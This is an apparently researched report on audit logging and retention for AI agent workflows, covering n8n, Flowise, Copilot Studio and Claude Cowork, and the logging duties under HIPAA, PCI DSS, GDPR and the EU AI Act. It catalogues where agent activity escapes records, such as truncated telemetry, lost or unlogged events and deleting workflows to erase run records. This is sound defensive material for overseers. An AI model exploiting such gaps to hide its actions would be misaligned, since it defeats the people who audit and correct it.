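| Abuse monitoring log | OpenAI | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | OpenAI, to enforce its usage policies |
| Stored response | OpenAI | At least 30 days with the Responses interface | The clinic's developers, through the API |
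| Patient record | The clinic | As long as the clinic keeps records | Staff with suitable database accounts |
| Staff message | Messaging service | Depends on the service's settings | Everyone in the channel |
| Agent memory (OpenAI conversation) | OpenAI | Until deleted | Anyone whose agent or program can open the conversation |
| Document index | OpenAI | Until deleted | Anyone whose agent or program can search it |
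| Telemetry with content | Monitoring service | Depends on the service's settings | People with access to the monitoring service |

### When a harmless mailbox starts to receive referrals

Suppose the practice manager had built the workflow for the general enquiries mailbox, to log questions about parking and opening hours, and someone had approved it on that basis. A year later, a nearby surgery finds the mailbox's address on the clinic's website and starts sending referrals there.

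The workflow's trigger, prompt, steps and credentials are unchanged when the first patient referral arrives. It processes the referral the same way it processes a question about parking, so patient data goes to the model provider and into the execution record. No step fails and nobody edits the workflow, so nothing prompts a new review. The approval covered the workflow's design, but the sensitivity of the data depends on what people outside the organization send.

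Companies that run an agent builder for others have a similar problem. In *PCI Data retention in workflow execution history*, a post on n8n's forum, an operator said card data might arrive through the triggers of some customers' workflows, which the operator did not control. The operator wanted to stop saving histories for whole projects, but at the time could find a setting only for a single workflow or the entire installation.

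Since version 2.26.0, n8n Enterprise administrators have been able to hide execution data across an entire installation, regardless of individual workflow settings. This would stop most colleagues from reading an unexpected referral, but n8n would still store it and send its text to the model provider. To keep the text from reaching the provider, the clinic would need to check incoming emails before the model step, or give referrals a separate address and keep watching for any sent to the wrong one.

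### UpGuard's study of exposed Flowise servers

An agent builder can also expose workflows to strangers if its owner doesn't require a login. UpGuard (2025), which sells software for monitoring suppliers' security, tested about 1,000 internet-facing servers running Flowise, an agent builder that companies can run themselves or use as a hosted service. It found 156 servers that anyone could browse without logging in, though it gives the number as 158 elsewhere. All the instances on Flowise's own hosted service required a login.

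Of the 156 open servers, 91 had at least two workflows, so their owners had probably gone beyond a first trial. One server had more than 100 workflows. About half of the open servers had stored credentials, mostly for model providers and databases. Flowise hid them, but someone had also typed a database password in plain text directly into a workflow step.

Visitors could change the workflows as well as read them. UpGuard made no changes, but pointed out that an attacker could add a step that sends users' data elsewhere. The open workflows included ones for financial advice, weight loss and booking rental properties.

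The documents UpGuard found exposed on these Flowise servers were already public, and none contained confidential or personal data. A section for storing customers' contact details was empty on every server. UpGuard concluded that exposed Flowise servers were less likely to leak personal data than to reveal how a business's workflows operate. It had found sensitive uploads in its earlier studies of Langflow and Chroma, a database for document indexes.

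The study therefore provides no evidence that regulated data leaked from Flowise, but it does show that many owners left out a basic protection. UpGuard's finding about documents covers only what people had uploaded. A weight-loss chatbot could still receive health details from its users even if its index held no private documents.

### Full logs and data minimisation

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only the personal data needed for a purpose. It conflicts with the needs of investigators, who can't know beforehand which details will matter. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, warn that a complete log may contain the full task, the agent's intermediate reasoning and any personal data it retrieved, which would make the log a valuable target for attackers.

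Surapani and colleagues recommend logging a tool's inputs with the sensitive fields removed. That works when the investigator only needs to know which tool ran and when. The clinic, however, also needs the date of birth in the log to see whether the model returned the daughter's date or something later in the workflow changed it.

Keeping too little execution data also makes workflows harder to troubleshoot. In *Add New Secret/Censored Field Type*, another post on n8n's forum, a user reports often turning off execution history in production to protect sensitive values, which made troubleshooting "a nightmare". The user asked for a way to hide only selected fields.

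### What each remedy keeps

Redaction in n8n hides execution data from people who open a run, but leaves the status, timing and names of the steps visible. The copy in n8n's database is unchanged, according to *Redact execution data*. Administrators and certain project owners can reveal the data if they may use all the workflow's credentials, and n8n can log each attempt to do so. Someone with only the Editor role in a team project can't reveal the data, even for a workflow they built.

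When n8n hides a step's data, it still keeps almost everything for an investigator. Hiding the data protects patients from curious colleagues but not from someone who steals the database. Data that a code step prints to the server's log remains readable, and so does anything the workflow sends back to an outside caller. n8n hides either all of a step's data or none of it, so the clinic couldn't hide the medical history and leave the date of birth visible.

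Some products replace hidden data with a hash, a short code calculated from the original. Upstash's workflow product does this for the body or headers of a workflow's steps. The hash can't be turned back into text, but an investigator who still has the original can calculate its hash and check for a match. The match has to be exact, so this works poorly when the investigator can only guess at the original. Hashing a date of birth on its own would protect it badly, because a century has only about 36,500 dates and a computer can try them all.

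With content capture off, telemetry never receives the prompt or the answer. This protects patients most in that copy of the data, but the clinic can't recover the content later. AI SDK also replaces detailed errors in its traces with a generic failure message when a developer turns off capture of either inputs or outputs.

OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems handling sensitive content put the prompt and answer in a separate store with its own access rules and keep only a reference to them in the span. The clinic could encrypt that store and deny engineers access to it while still letting them see the timings. An investigator with permission could read everything, but the clinic would have one more collection of patient data to protect and eventually delete. OpenTelemetry has not yet documented a common way to record these references.

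With short retention, the clinic keeps full evidence for a limited time and then destroys it. The period would need to be longer than staff usually take to notice a mistake. The clinic can tag a run under investigation to preserve it, but only if someone finds the problem before the evidence is destroyed.

n8n also lets administrators save only failed runs, and its documentation gives this as an example of how to reduce stored data. That setting would be a poor choice for the clinic. When the workflow writes the daughter's date of birth to the patient's record, every step succeeds, so n8n would save no data from the run that caused the error.

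| n8n setting | Error found after three days | Error found after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Email text and model's answer available | Execution record deleted |
| Redaction on | Both available to someone who may reveal them | Execution record deleted |
| Only failed runs saved | No record, because the run succeeded | No record |
| Seven-day retention | Both available | Execution record deleted |
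| 60-day retention | Both available | Both available |

A setting may also fail to work as described. TimoK reports in *Execution data is written to the database even when it is disabled* that n8n 2.18.5 kept execution data even though the settings to save it were off. The installation used queue mode, in which separate worker programs carry out the runs. Another forum user explained that the workers need the database during a run, but n8n should have removed the data afterwards. This is one user's report about one version. A company can check its own installation by running a test with invented data and then looking for that data in the database.

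The clinic could reduce the conflict by not storing a second copy of the email. The mailbox already has the original, so a separate, restricted log could store only the email's identifier and the four facts the model returned. An investigator could compare those facts with the email and find the wrong date, while the page of medical history would stay out of the log. The clinic would have to keep the email for as long as the log, and build the log itself, because n8n's redaction can't select individual fields.

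## What the logs record and what they miss

Suppose a receptionist notices a wrong date of birth three days after an agent run wrote it. The clinic may have five records to search: n8n's audit log, n8n's execution record, telemetry, the model provider's log and the patient database's log. Even with all five, the clinic may be unable to link the change to a person or explain why the model used that date.

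### Five records of one run

The table assumes a well-equipped clinic. The clinic pays for n8n's Enterprise plan, sends n8n's audit events to a separate log, keeps execution records for the default 14 days and collects n8n's basic telemetry, which leaves out prompts and answers. It uses Anthropic's Claude through the API and has turned on query logging in the patient database, which is off by default in many databases.

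| | n8n audit events | n8n execution record | Basic telemetry | Anthropic's activity log | Database log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | None, because a schedule started the run | Nobody who started the run, only people named in the email | None | None for the run | None |
| Agent | Workflow name and run ID | The workflow and its steps | Workflow and run identifiers | None | None |
| Credential | Only changes to it | Inferred from each step's settings | None | Creation of the API key | The account name |
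| Data touched | None | The email, the model's answer and the row written | Number of items | None | The row, and possibly the values |
| Action | Run and steps started and finished | Each step's input and output | Steps, times and status | None for an ordinary request | The insertion or update |
| Reason | None | The email and answer, but not why the model chose that date | None | None | None |

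In this case the clinic can trace the error. The database log shows that the workflow's account changed the patient's row shortly after two o'clock. The n8n events show one run at that time and give its ID. Someone can use that ID to open the execution record and see that the email contained two dates and the model returned the daughter's.

The clinic has to match the database entry to the run by time and patient, because the two logs share no identifier. This is easy with one run a night but would be much harder if several workflows were writing to the same table at once.

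If the receptionist notices the error after three weeks, n8n has already deleted the execution record. The other records show that a run took place and that a row changed, but none contains the model's answer. The clinic still has the email, so it could guess that the model picked the wrong date, but it couldn't rule out a fault in a later step.

The practice manager could make the execution record more useful by asking the model to return the sentence in which it found each date. n8n would save that sentence with the answer, and an investigator could see at once that it was about the daughter. The clinic could check the sentence, though it would not prove how the model chose the date.

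Anthropic's column is nearly empty because the activity log for API customers leaves out prompts and responses, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*. The log covers events such as new members, new API keys and file downloads. Customers retrieve it through the Compliance API, which Anthropic opened to API customers in March 2026. Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026) mentions that health and finance companies need detailed records of who accessed what. The clinic could learn who created the workflow's key, but not what the workflow sent with it. A clinic that used OpenAI's Responses interface could retrieve the stored response.

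### What n8n's audit events leave out

n8n's *Stream logs to external systems* lists more than 100 events that n8n can send to a company's own logging tools. This feature, called log streaming, comes only with the Enterprise plan, both on n8n's cloud and on a company's own server. A clinic on a cheaper plan would have to rely mainly on its execution records.

When a run starts, n8n sends an event with the run's ID, the workflow's ID and name, and how the run began. The event also includes the ID of the user who owns the run, unless n8n starts the run itself, for example on a schedule. n8n always starts the clinic's workflow itself, so no event for its runs names a user. Since October 2026, n8n has treated every run as acting as a person when deciding which credentials the run may use, but its documentation still lists no user ID for scheduled runs.

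n8n's records of administrators' actions can be much more precise. If an administrator lowers the limit on how often programs may read from n8n's API from 1,200 requests to 100, the event names the administrator and gives both numbers. A run that changes thirty-one patient records produces no comparable entry.

The list has events for creating, sharing, updating and deleting a credential, but none for using one. An investigator can sometimes infer use from the workflow's settings. If an event shows that the "Patient database" step ran at two o'clock, and the settings attach a credential to that step, the run presumably used that credential. This works only if nobody has changed the settings since.

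Suppose the receptionist who may use the practice manager's database credential attaches it to a workflow of her own and reads the whole patient table. The audit log could show that someone created and ran a new workflow, but it would contain no event for the use of the credential. Someone would have to open the workflow to find out which account it used. For companies that keep their secrets outside n8n, the log covers changes to the connection with the outside system but not a workflow's retrieval of a password, though the outside system may log that itself.

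When a run fails, n8n's event includes the last step that ran, the type of that step and the error message. The event for a successful run, such as the one that wrote the daughter's date of birth, adds little more than a mark that the run succeeded.

The logs better identify who started a workflow when a person has an AI assistant start it through n8n's built-in MCP server. n8n then records the user's ID, name and email address, the assistant's registered ID, the tool it called, the workflow and the outcome. These log events do not cover workflows that a maker has opened to assistants with a separate MCP trigger step. Assistants report their own names, so n8n advises customers to count by the registered ID.

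n8n can also send events when a model generates text, calls a tool or searches a document index. Its documentation names these events without describing their fields, so a clinic would have to run a test with invented data to learn whether they contain the text of a referral.

### Lost events and deleted workflows

An event on n8n's list can still fail to reach the company's log. n8n writes each event to a file on its own server before forwarding it, so that it can resend undelivered events after a restart. On larger installations, several n8n programs may share one disk. If they write to the same file, their entries can become mixed or corrupted and n8n can lose events, so an administrator has to give each program a separate file.

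n8n also stops sending events to a destination for a while after repeated failures, by default five within a minute. If the company uses syslog, a common format for sending logs between machines, n8n's default transport is UDP, which doesn't confirm delivery. An event lost on the network would leave no sign in either place. Administrators can choose a more reliable transport.

An administrator also chooses which events to send. n8n's list includes events for turning off two-factor login and changing API limits, but none for changing the log-streaming settings. If someone stopped sending credential events for a week, the company's log might look as if none had occurred.

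Workato, which sells an automation platform, leaves out the log lines for individual steps when a run's log file exceeds 40 MB, according to its *Activity audit log file details and sample data*. The runs that lose this detail may be the ones that touched the most records.

Execution records can disappear before their 14-day retention period ends. Valadon reports in The Hacker News that GitGuardian's researchers, testing on the company's own n8n installation, used workflows to read stored data and then deleted the workflows. This also removed the records of those runs from the interface, though copies may survive elsewhere, such as in database backups.

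A maker can cause the same loss by tidying up. If the practice manager replaces the nightly workflow with a better version and deletes the old one, the clinic loses the email texts and model answers from the old version's runs. With log streaming, the events n8n had sent to the company's own log would still show that the workflow ran and that someone deleted it, but not what data it had handled.

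### Why the database may see only one account

To write to the patient table, n8n logs in to the database with the stored username and password. The database log can record the account, the time, the command and perhaps the network address of the n8n server, but not the workflow's name, the run's ID or the person who started it, because an ordinary login has no field for them.

Suppose that on the same day the nightly workflow adds patients, the practice manager reruns it by hand to catch a late referral, and the receptionist's own workflow reads the table. All three use the same credential from the same server, so their entries in the database log differ only in their times and commands.

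A service account used only by the nightly workflow would separate its changes from everyone else's. It wouldn't show who started a run by hand, because manual and scheduled runs would share the account. To identify that person, the clinic would have to combine the database log with n8n's events, which include a user ID for manual runs.

Some products record more. StrongDM's *Node Logs* describes a database gateway whose log entries can include the full query, the individual user's ID and the network address the query came from. GitLab's *Audit event schema and examples* describes the events recorded when an AI agent on GitLab's software development platform starts a session or calls a tool. These events identify both the agent and the human behind it. A delegated token could carry similar information to other systems, but the clinic's database accepts only a username and password.

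### Copilot Studio's records and their limits

Microsoft's Copilot Studio produces two main records. The first is telemetry, which Microsoft sends automatically to its tools for administrators and security teams. In one sample event, a user named Alex Smith asks an agent about the weather in Seattle. The event includes Smith's name, email address and network address, the agent's name and ID, the tool the agent called, the values it sent and the result. A shared conversation ID connects the question, the tool call and the answer.

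The telemetry has four documented limits, all still on Microsoft's page:

- Microsoft captures telemetry only for authenticated sessions, so an agent on a public website that lets visitors ask questions without signing in leaves none.
- It excludes multi-tenant agents, which serve more than one organisation's Microsoft account.
- It does not log agents whose names are longer than 42 characters.
- It truncates large output messages, tool arguments, tool responses and agent descriptions.

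The limit on name length is easy to exceed by accident. An agent called "Nightly referral intake for patient records" would leave no telemetry because its name is 43 characters long, while "Nightly referral intake" would be within the limit. Microsoft does not mention any warning to the maker. A company can list its agents and check for long names, but only if someone there knows about the limit.

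Truncation affects the steps that handle the most data. If an agent retrieves a long medical history, the log may show which tool it called but only the first part of the result. Microsoft also redacts sensitive data in messages and in tool inputs and outputs, so administrators cannot see it. An investigator looking for a wrong date of birth may not find it in the log.

Microsoft does not explain whether a scheduled run counts as an authenticated session when no person has signed in, so a clinic considering Copilot Studio would need to test this. The sample events also have no separate field for the account whose credential opened the connection. If a receptionist uses an agent that the practice manager built with maker-provided credentials, the telemetry would presumably record the receptionist, while the database would record the practice manager.

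The other record is an audit log in Purview, Microsoft's compliance service. According to Microsoft, it covers administrative events and interaction events. Administrative events include creating, deleting, publishing and sharing an agent, and changing how its users sign in. Interaction events show that a person used an agent and contain the date and time, the user ID and the conversation ID, but not the text of the conversation.

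A separate Purview tool is meant to retrieve the text, but there may be none to retrieve, because a company can set the retention period for these conversations to zero days. The interaction log also leaves out interactions on some channels, by users without a Microsoft 365 licence, and in customer accounts that Microsoft runs under FedRAMP. One action can produce several entries, so the number of entries is not the number of actions.

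### Datadog's tests of the Copilot Studio audit log

Microsoft states that the audit log collects administrative events by default and that customers can't turn the collection off. Researchers at Datadog, which sells security monitoring software, tested whether these events reach the log (*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, Datadog Security Labs, 2026). They created an agent, made changes that Microsoft lists as logged, waited 24 hours and searched the log. Four kinds of change, concerning sharing, sign-in settings, logging settings and publication, had left no entry.

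Datadog reported the problem on 2 September 2025. Microsoft reproduced it within two weeks and rated it "Important". By early October Microsoft had fixed the logging, and Datadog confirmed that all four events now appeared. Microsoft replied that a fifth event Datadog had reported was working as intended, and changed its documentation to match.

In November two of the four events were missing again. Microsoft said it was preparing another fix, due in January 2026. When Datadog retested, the events appeared occasionally or not at all. In March Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the fault, and Datadog published its account on 10 March while the two companies still disagreed. Microsoft's current list still includes all four events.

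Datadog sells tools that monitor these logs, so it gains when customers worry about them. But Microsoft reproduced and fixed the original fault, so the evidence for that fault doesn't come from Datadog alone. The later fault is less certain. It might affect only some customers, or appear only under conditions that Microsoft's engineers didn't recreate. Datadog did not report that anyone had exploited the gap.

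Missing administrative events are worse for an auditor than an incomplete description of a run, because an auditor who finds no record of a change to an agent's sign-in settings will normally conclude that nobody changed them. That conclusion would have been unreliable from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, and Datadog's later results suggest it may have remained unreliable for some customers.

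A company can repeat the basic check by changing a setting on a test agent and looking for the log entry the next day. It should do this more than once, because one of the events Datadog found missing later reappeared in the logs only some of the time.

### Claude Cowork's launch outside the audit log

Anthropic's Cowork reads and changes files in folders that a user selects and can act through connected services. Anthropic released it as a research preview on 12 January 2026, at first only for individual subscribers on its Max plan (Anthropic, *Release notes*). It reached Team and Enterprise plans on 23 January (Anthropic, *Cowork*). From 25 February, users could schedule recurring tasks, so an employee could build something close to the clinic's nightly workflow without an agent builder.

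Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, as archived on 27 March, stated that Cowork activity was missing from audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports. Cowork stored conversation history on users' computers, where administrators could not manage or export it. The page told organisations that needed audit trails for compliance not to "enable Cowork for regulated workloads."

Despite this clear advice, Cowork was on by default for every organisation until an owner turned it off, so an owner who never read the help page could have employees using it with regulated data. The switch applied to the whole organisation, so a hospital that wanted Cowork for its marketing staff but not its clinics had to contact Anthropic.

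Cowork became generally available on 9 April, and enterprise administrators could now turn it on for only some teams. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* also announced more telemetry, with events that record tool calls, the files Cowork read or changed, and whether a person or an automatic rule approved each action. It did not announce Compliance API coverage for Cowork sessions.

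In the telemetry, every event caused by one request has the same ID, so a security team can follow the request through all its tool calls. The telemetry also includes a record of approvals, which none of the clinic's five records contains. But Anthropic sends no events until an administrator enters the address of a collector, the program that receives them.

A wrong collector address can cause a gap in the logs that is hard to notice. For Cowork sessions that run on Anthropic's servers, the address must meet several conditions, such as using a public hostname rather than a numerical address. If it doesn't, Anthropic explains, those sessions send nothing. The administrator can still save the settings, however, and sessions on employees' computers may continue to report normally. Anthropic told customers in March that telemetry did not replace audit logging for compliance, and its current help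 page repeats this.

### What the Compliance API now covers

Sometime after Cowork came to the web and mobile phones in July, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta for Enterprise customers. It let compliance teams retrieve prompts, responses and tool activity from Cowork sessions, with a verified user ID and the time of each message. The beta also covered Claude Code, except for its web version and sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

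The current version of Anthropic's help page *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* no longer has the warning about regulated workloads. Anthropic's guide to integrations now labels coverage of some newer products as beta, but not coverage of Cowork. Companies on the Team plan can still use Cowork, but they don't get these records because the Compliance API is available only to Enterprise and API customers.

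Even on the Enterprise plan, the records are incomplete. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the company builds the transcript of a session run on an employee's computer from the requests that Cowork sends to Claude and the answers that Claude returns. It saves these only while the organisation has the Compliance API turned on and the employee is signed in with an Enterprise account. Sessions under a zero-retention agreement do not appear.

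The transcript never includes the model's reasoning. Images and PDF files appear only as markers, so the transcript of a session about a scanned referral letter might show that Claude received an image but not what the letter said. By default, the service truncates tool inputs and results to 10,000 bytes, though a reviewer can request about a hundred times as much.

Anthropic also warns that a transcript shows what Claude was asked to do and what it returned, not what happened on the computer. If Claude returns a command to delete a file and the connection fails before the computer sends back a result, the transcript will contain only the command, and a reviewer could not tell from it whether the file was deleted.

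Runs of scheduled tasks on Anthropic's servers are easier to attribute than runs of the clinic's n8n workflow. Each run is a separate session that belongs to an agent with its own ID, and the record can also include who initiated the run. It does not include the task's name or schedule. Filtering sessions by user returns only those the user owns, so a reviewer who searched by the practice manager's ID would miss the runs of her scheduled tasks.

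Anthropic keeps transcripts from employees' computers for six years unless the organisation sets another period. If the organisation has turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, Anthropic keeps them for at most 30 days. The clinic would be subject to the 30-day limit, so it would have to copy transcripts to its own archive every month to keep a longer record.

### Why a missing record cannot be filled in later

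In its training course, Anthropic tells administrators to set up recording before employees get access, because turning it on later leaves permanent gaps. The Compliance API does not list sessions that ended before recording began. If a session was already running, its record starts with the first request captured.

Much of what an investigator needs exists only during the run. The clinic's workflow puts together a prompt, receives an answer, picks out four facts and writes them to the database. The prompt and the answer are held in the computer's memory, which the software reuses once the run ends. Unless n8n or the model provider has saved a copy, the investigator cannot retrieve them.

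The clinic could try to recreate the run by sending the same email to the model again. The model might return the correct date this time, because its answers can vary. The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model, or the practice manager may have improved the prompt since then. A second run shows what the workflow does now, so it is useful for testing a repair, but it is weak evidence of what happened that night.

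Other records can sometimes supply part of what the logs miss. The email is still in the mailbox, the wrong date is in the database, and a database backup might show when the date first appeared. The clinic could conclude from these that the workflow probably introduced the error, but it could not establish what the model returned. If the model searches the database before deciding what to do, more information is lost, because searches leave the data unchanged. For example, a backup would not show that the model had first read another patient's history.

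Some records missing from the logs are kept elsewhere. In the first months of Cowork, the conversation history was on employees' computers, so a company could have asked an employee for it. This would have worked only if the employee, who might have been the person under investigation, still had the computer and had not deleted the history.

Records can be lost when their retention period ends. If an organisation shortens its retention period for Cowork, the Compliance API immediately stops returning the older transcripts. Lengthening the period later does not restore expired transcripts. In n8n, too, a longer retention period protects only the records that still exist.

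## What the law requires to be logged

The clinic's duty to log its nightly run depends on what data the run handled and where the clinic is. American health law and the card industry's rules already require logs for systems that hold patient records or card numbers, and neither exempts software agents. European data protection law requires security and proof of compliance but imposes no general duty to log each access. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require automatic logs, but only for high-risk systems.

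### Patient records under the HIPAA Security Rule

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle electronic patient data for them. HHS, the US health department, summarises the rule as requiring "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards. If the clinic is American, the rule applies to both the clinic and the outside company whose model reads its referrals.

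eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, contains the requirement on audit controls. Organisations must have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in information systems that contain or use electronic patient data. Because the duty attaches to the system, it covers a change made by a workflow at two in the morning as well as one that a receptionist types at nine. The same section allows access only to "persons or software programs" with access rights, so the rule has provided for software users since HHS issued it in 2003.

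An American clinic would need logs from its referrals mailbox, n8n's execution records and the staff channel as well as its patient database, because they all contain patient data. A clinic that never turned on query logging in its database and had no other record of changes would probably be in breach.

The rule doesn't specify what data audit controls must gather or how often someone must review the reports, according to an explanation based on HHS guidance and reproduced by Ordr, a security vendor. Each organisation decides both, based on its risk analysis and technical capabilities. Another provision, 45 CFR 164.308, does require regular review of system activity, so a clinic that collects logs but never reviews them isn't complying.

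The rule comes closest to addressing attribution by requiring that each user have a unique name or number for "identifying and tracking user identity". If several workflows share one database account, the clinic could argue that it can still tell people apart because each has a separate n8n login. That argument fails if the clinic keeps no n8n events to match with the database log.

HIPAA also sets no retention period for audit logs. Organisations must keep the Security Rule's required documentation for six years, but it is debatable whether this includes the logs. Keeping them for six years is the cautious choice. By default, n8n keeps execution records for only 14 days.

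### The delayed HIPAA revision

On 6 January 2025, HHS proposed a much stricter Security Rule that would require organisations to monitor and record activity in real time and to retain those records. The rule is not yet final, and HHS has moved its projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026).

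The rule's official status changed from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) explains that even July 2027 is only a planning estimate. The existing rule continues to apply in the meantime.

HHS finished a different HIPAA rule in November 2026. *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) reports that it amends the Privacy Rule and is meant to give patients their records faster. The revision of the Security Rule, which contains the audit controls, is still pending.

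### Card payments under PCI DSS

PCI DSS is the card industry's security standard. Card companies and banks impose it by contract on businesses that store, process or transmit card data, so it applies in many countries regardless of local law.

Suppose the clinic adds a second workflow that reads failed payments from a billing database containing full card numbers. The model drafts a reminder to each patient, and the workflow updates the payment record. Under Requirement 10 of PCI DSS version 4.0.1, audit logs must be active for all system components and cardholder data. The rule would cover the billing database and any n8n server that receives the card numbers.

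The standard's list of events to log includes individual users' access to card data, administrators' actions, access to the logs themselves, failed logins, changes to accounts, and any stopping or pausing of a log. n8n's list of audit events doesn't include changes to its log-streaming settings, so the clinic would have to record a pause some other way.

Unlike HIPAA, PCI DSS also lists what each entry must contain. An entry for the billing workflow might look like this:

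| Required detail | Entry in the billing database's log |
|---|---|
| User identification | The workflow's service account |
| Type of event | Update |
| Date and time | 14 October, 02:00:14 |
| Success or failure | Success |
| Origin of the event | Network address of the n8n server |
| Affected data, system or resource | Payments table |

Every field has a value, and an assessor might well accept the entry. But it does not identify the run, the person who built the workflow or the model's answer that led to the update.

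The standard separately requires active logs for cardholder data in general, whoever or whatever is using it. A company would therefore have a weak case for not logging a scheduled run on the grounds that it isn't access by an "individual user".

Businesses must keep these logs for at least twelve months, with the latest three months immediately available. n8n's execution records would not meet this requirement by default. Keeping full execution records for a year could meet it but break PCI DSS's storage rules, which require businesses to make stored card numbers unreadable and forbid most of them from keeping a card's security code after the payment is authorised.

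The clinic could send n8n's basic events, which leave out the data, to a separate log and keep that log for a year. It would be better to have its payment company hold the card numbers and give the workflow only reference codes, because the standard would then no longer apply to much of the workflow.

### Loan customers under the US Safeguards Rule

The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses that aren't banks, such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. 16 CFR 314.4(c)(8) requires them to have controls to "monitor and log the activity of authorized users" and to detect when those users access customer information without authorisation. The requirement took effect in June 2023.

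A car dealer could use almost the same workflow as the clinic, with loan applications in place of referrals. If the workflow used an employee's login, its activity would count as an authorised user's, and the dealer would have to log it. It is less clear whether the dealer would have to log activity under a service account. The rule defines an authorised user as an employee, contractor, agent, customer or "other person" authorised to access the company's systems or data. "Agent" has its ordinary legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, and "other person" suggests that everyone on the list is a person.

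The sensible reading of the rule is that the dealer must log the workflow's activity. Another part of the same rule requires companies to limit access to authorised users, so if the workflow isn't one, it shouldn't be reading loan applications at all. Still, an explicit mention of software, like the one in HIPAA, would settle the matter.

The Safeguards Rule does not list the fields a log must contain or set a minimum period for keeping logs. A dealer that recorded only its service account's logins might claim to comply, but it would struggle to show how anyone could use that log to detect misuse of customer information.

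### Personal data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a European clinic's patient records and an online shop's customer addresses. It binds the organisation that decides why and how to use the data (the controller) and those that handle the data on its behalf (processors). Three of its articles are relevant to logging, but none imposes a general duty to log each access.

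Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for following the data protection principles, including accuracy and security, and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does. When the workflow writes the daughter's date of birth, a log would help the clinic show how the error arose and whether other records have it. But the clinic could also offer test results, written procedures or regular checks as evidence of compliance.

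Article 30 requires a record of processing activities, which is more general than an audit log. It describes things such as the purposes of the processing, the categories of data and the recipients. One entry could cover the nightly workflow for years without mentioning an individual patient or run. The clinic would still have to add the model provider to the recipients when it introduced the workflow. Article 30 exempts some small organisations, but in its original wording the exemption does not cover regular processing or the processing of health data.

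Article 32 of the GDPR requires security that is appropriate to the risk. Its examples include encryption and regular testing, but not logging. A regulator may still treat poor logging as a breach of the article. In January 2026 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined the public employment service France Travail €5 million under Article 32 after attackers took over advisers' accounts. Among other failings, CNIL found that the logging was too weak to detect abnormal behaviour.

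A 2016 EU directive on police data explicitly requires automated systems to log when someone consults, alters, discloses or erases personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the log must make it possible to establish the reason, the date and time and, as far as possible, the person's identity. The EU adopted the GDPR on the same day without an equivalent provision, so it is hard to argue that Article 32 implies such a duty for every organisation.

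Customers may be entitled to ask about the logs a company keeps. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that people have a right to learn when and why a controller's staff consulted their data. This right doesn't normally extend to the employees' names. A clinic's patients have the same right even if the clinic keeps no logs, but the clinic may then be unable to answer them.

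### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to a logging law written for AI. *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it operates after release.

Article 12 sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act specifies no fields for other high-risk systems, so it doesn't expressly require their logs to name anyone.

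The Act divides logging duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into service, and deployers, who use it. Both must keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* contains the deployer's. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

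A company that builds its own workflow might have both sets of duties. The AI Act's definition of "putting into service" covers supplying a system for one's own use, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the clinic's workflow were high-risk, the clinic could be both its provider and its deployer. It would then have to build in the logging and keep the logs.

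n8n's default of 14 days would be too short for a deployer that relied on execution records. The phrase "under their control" also matters. A clinic could extend the retention period on its own n8n server, but it couldn't make OpenAI keep its abuse monitoring log for six months.

Since logs may contain personal data, the clinic would also need a reason under the GDPR to keep them for that long. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for setting retention schedules. But the minimum would not justify keeping every referral in full for six months if a shorter record served the purpose.

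### The delay to December 2027

The logging duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July and published on 24 July, postponed them, mainly because the technical standards companies needed and the national bodies meant to assess their systems were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
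|---|---|---|
| Systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are, or form a safety part of, regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, no company has a duty under Articles 12, 19 or 26(6) of the EU AI Act to log what its agents do. Other parts of the Act already apply, and it is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

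The delay also widens an exemption for older systems. The amended Act covers a high-risk system already in service on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private company that launched a high-risk workflow in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design would not have to add the logs. Avoiding such a change may be difficult, because model providers withdraw old models and switching to a new one might count as significant. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

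The omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is qualified to examine, and being an agent doesn't in itself make a system high-risk.

### Why many office workflows are not high-risk

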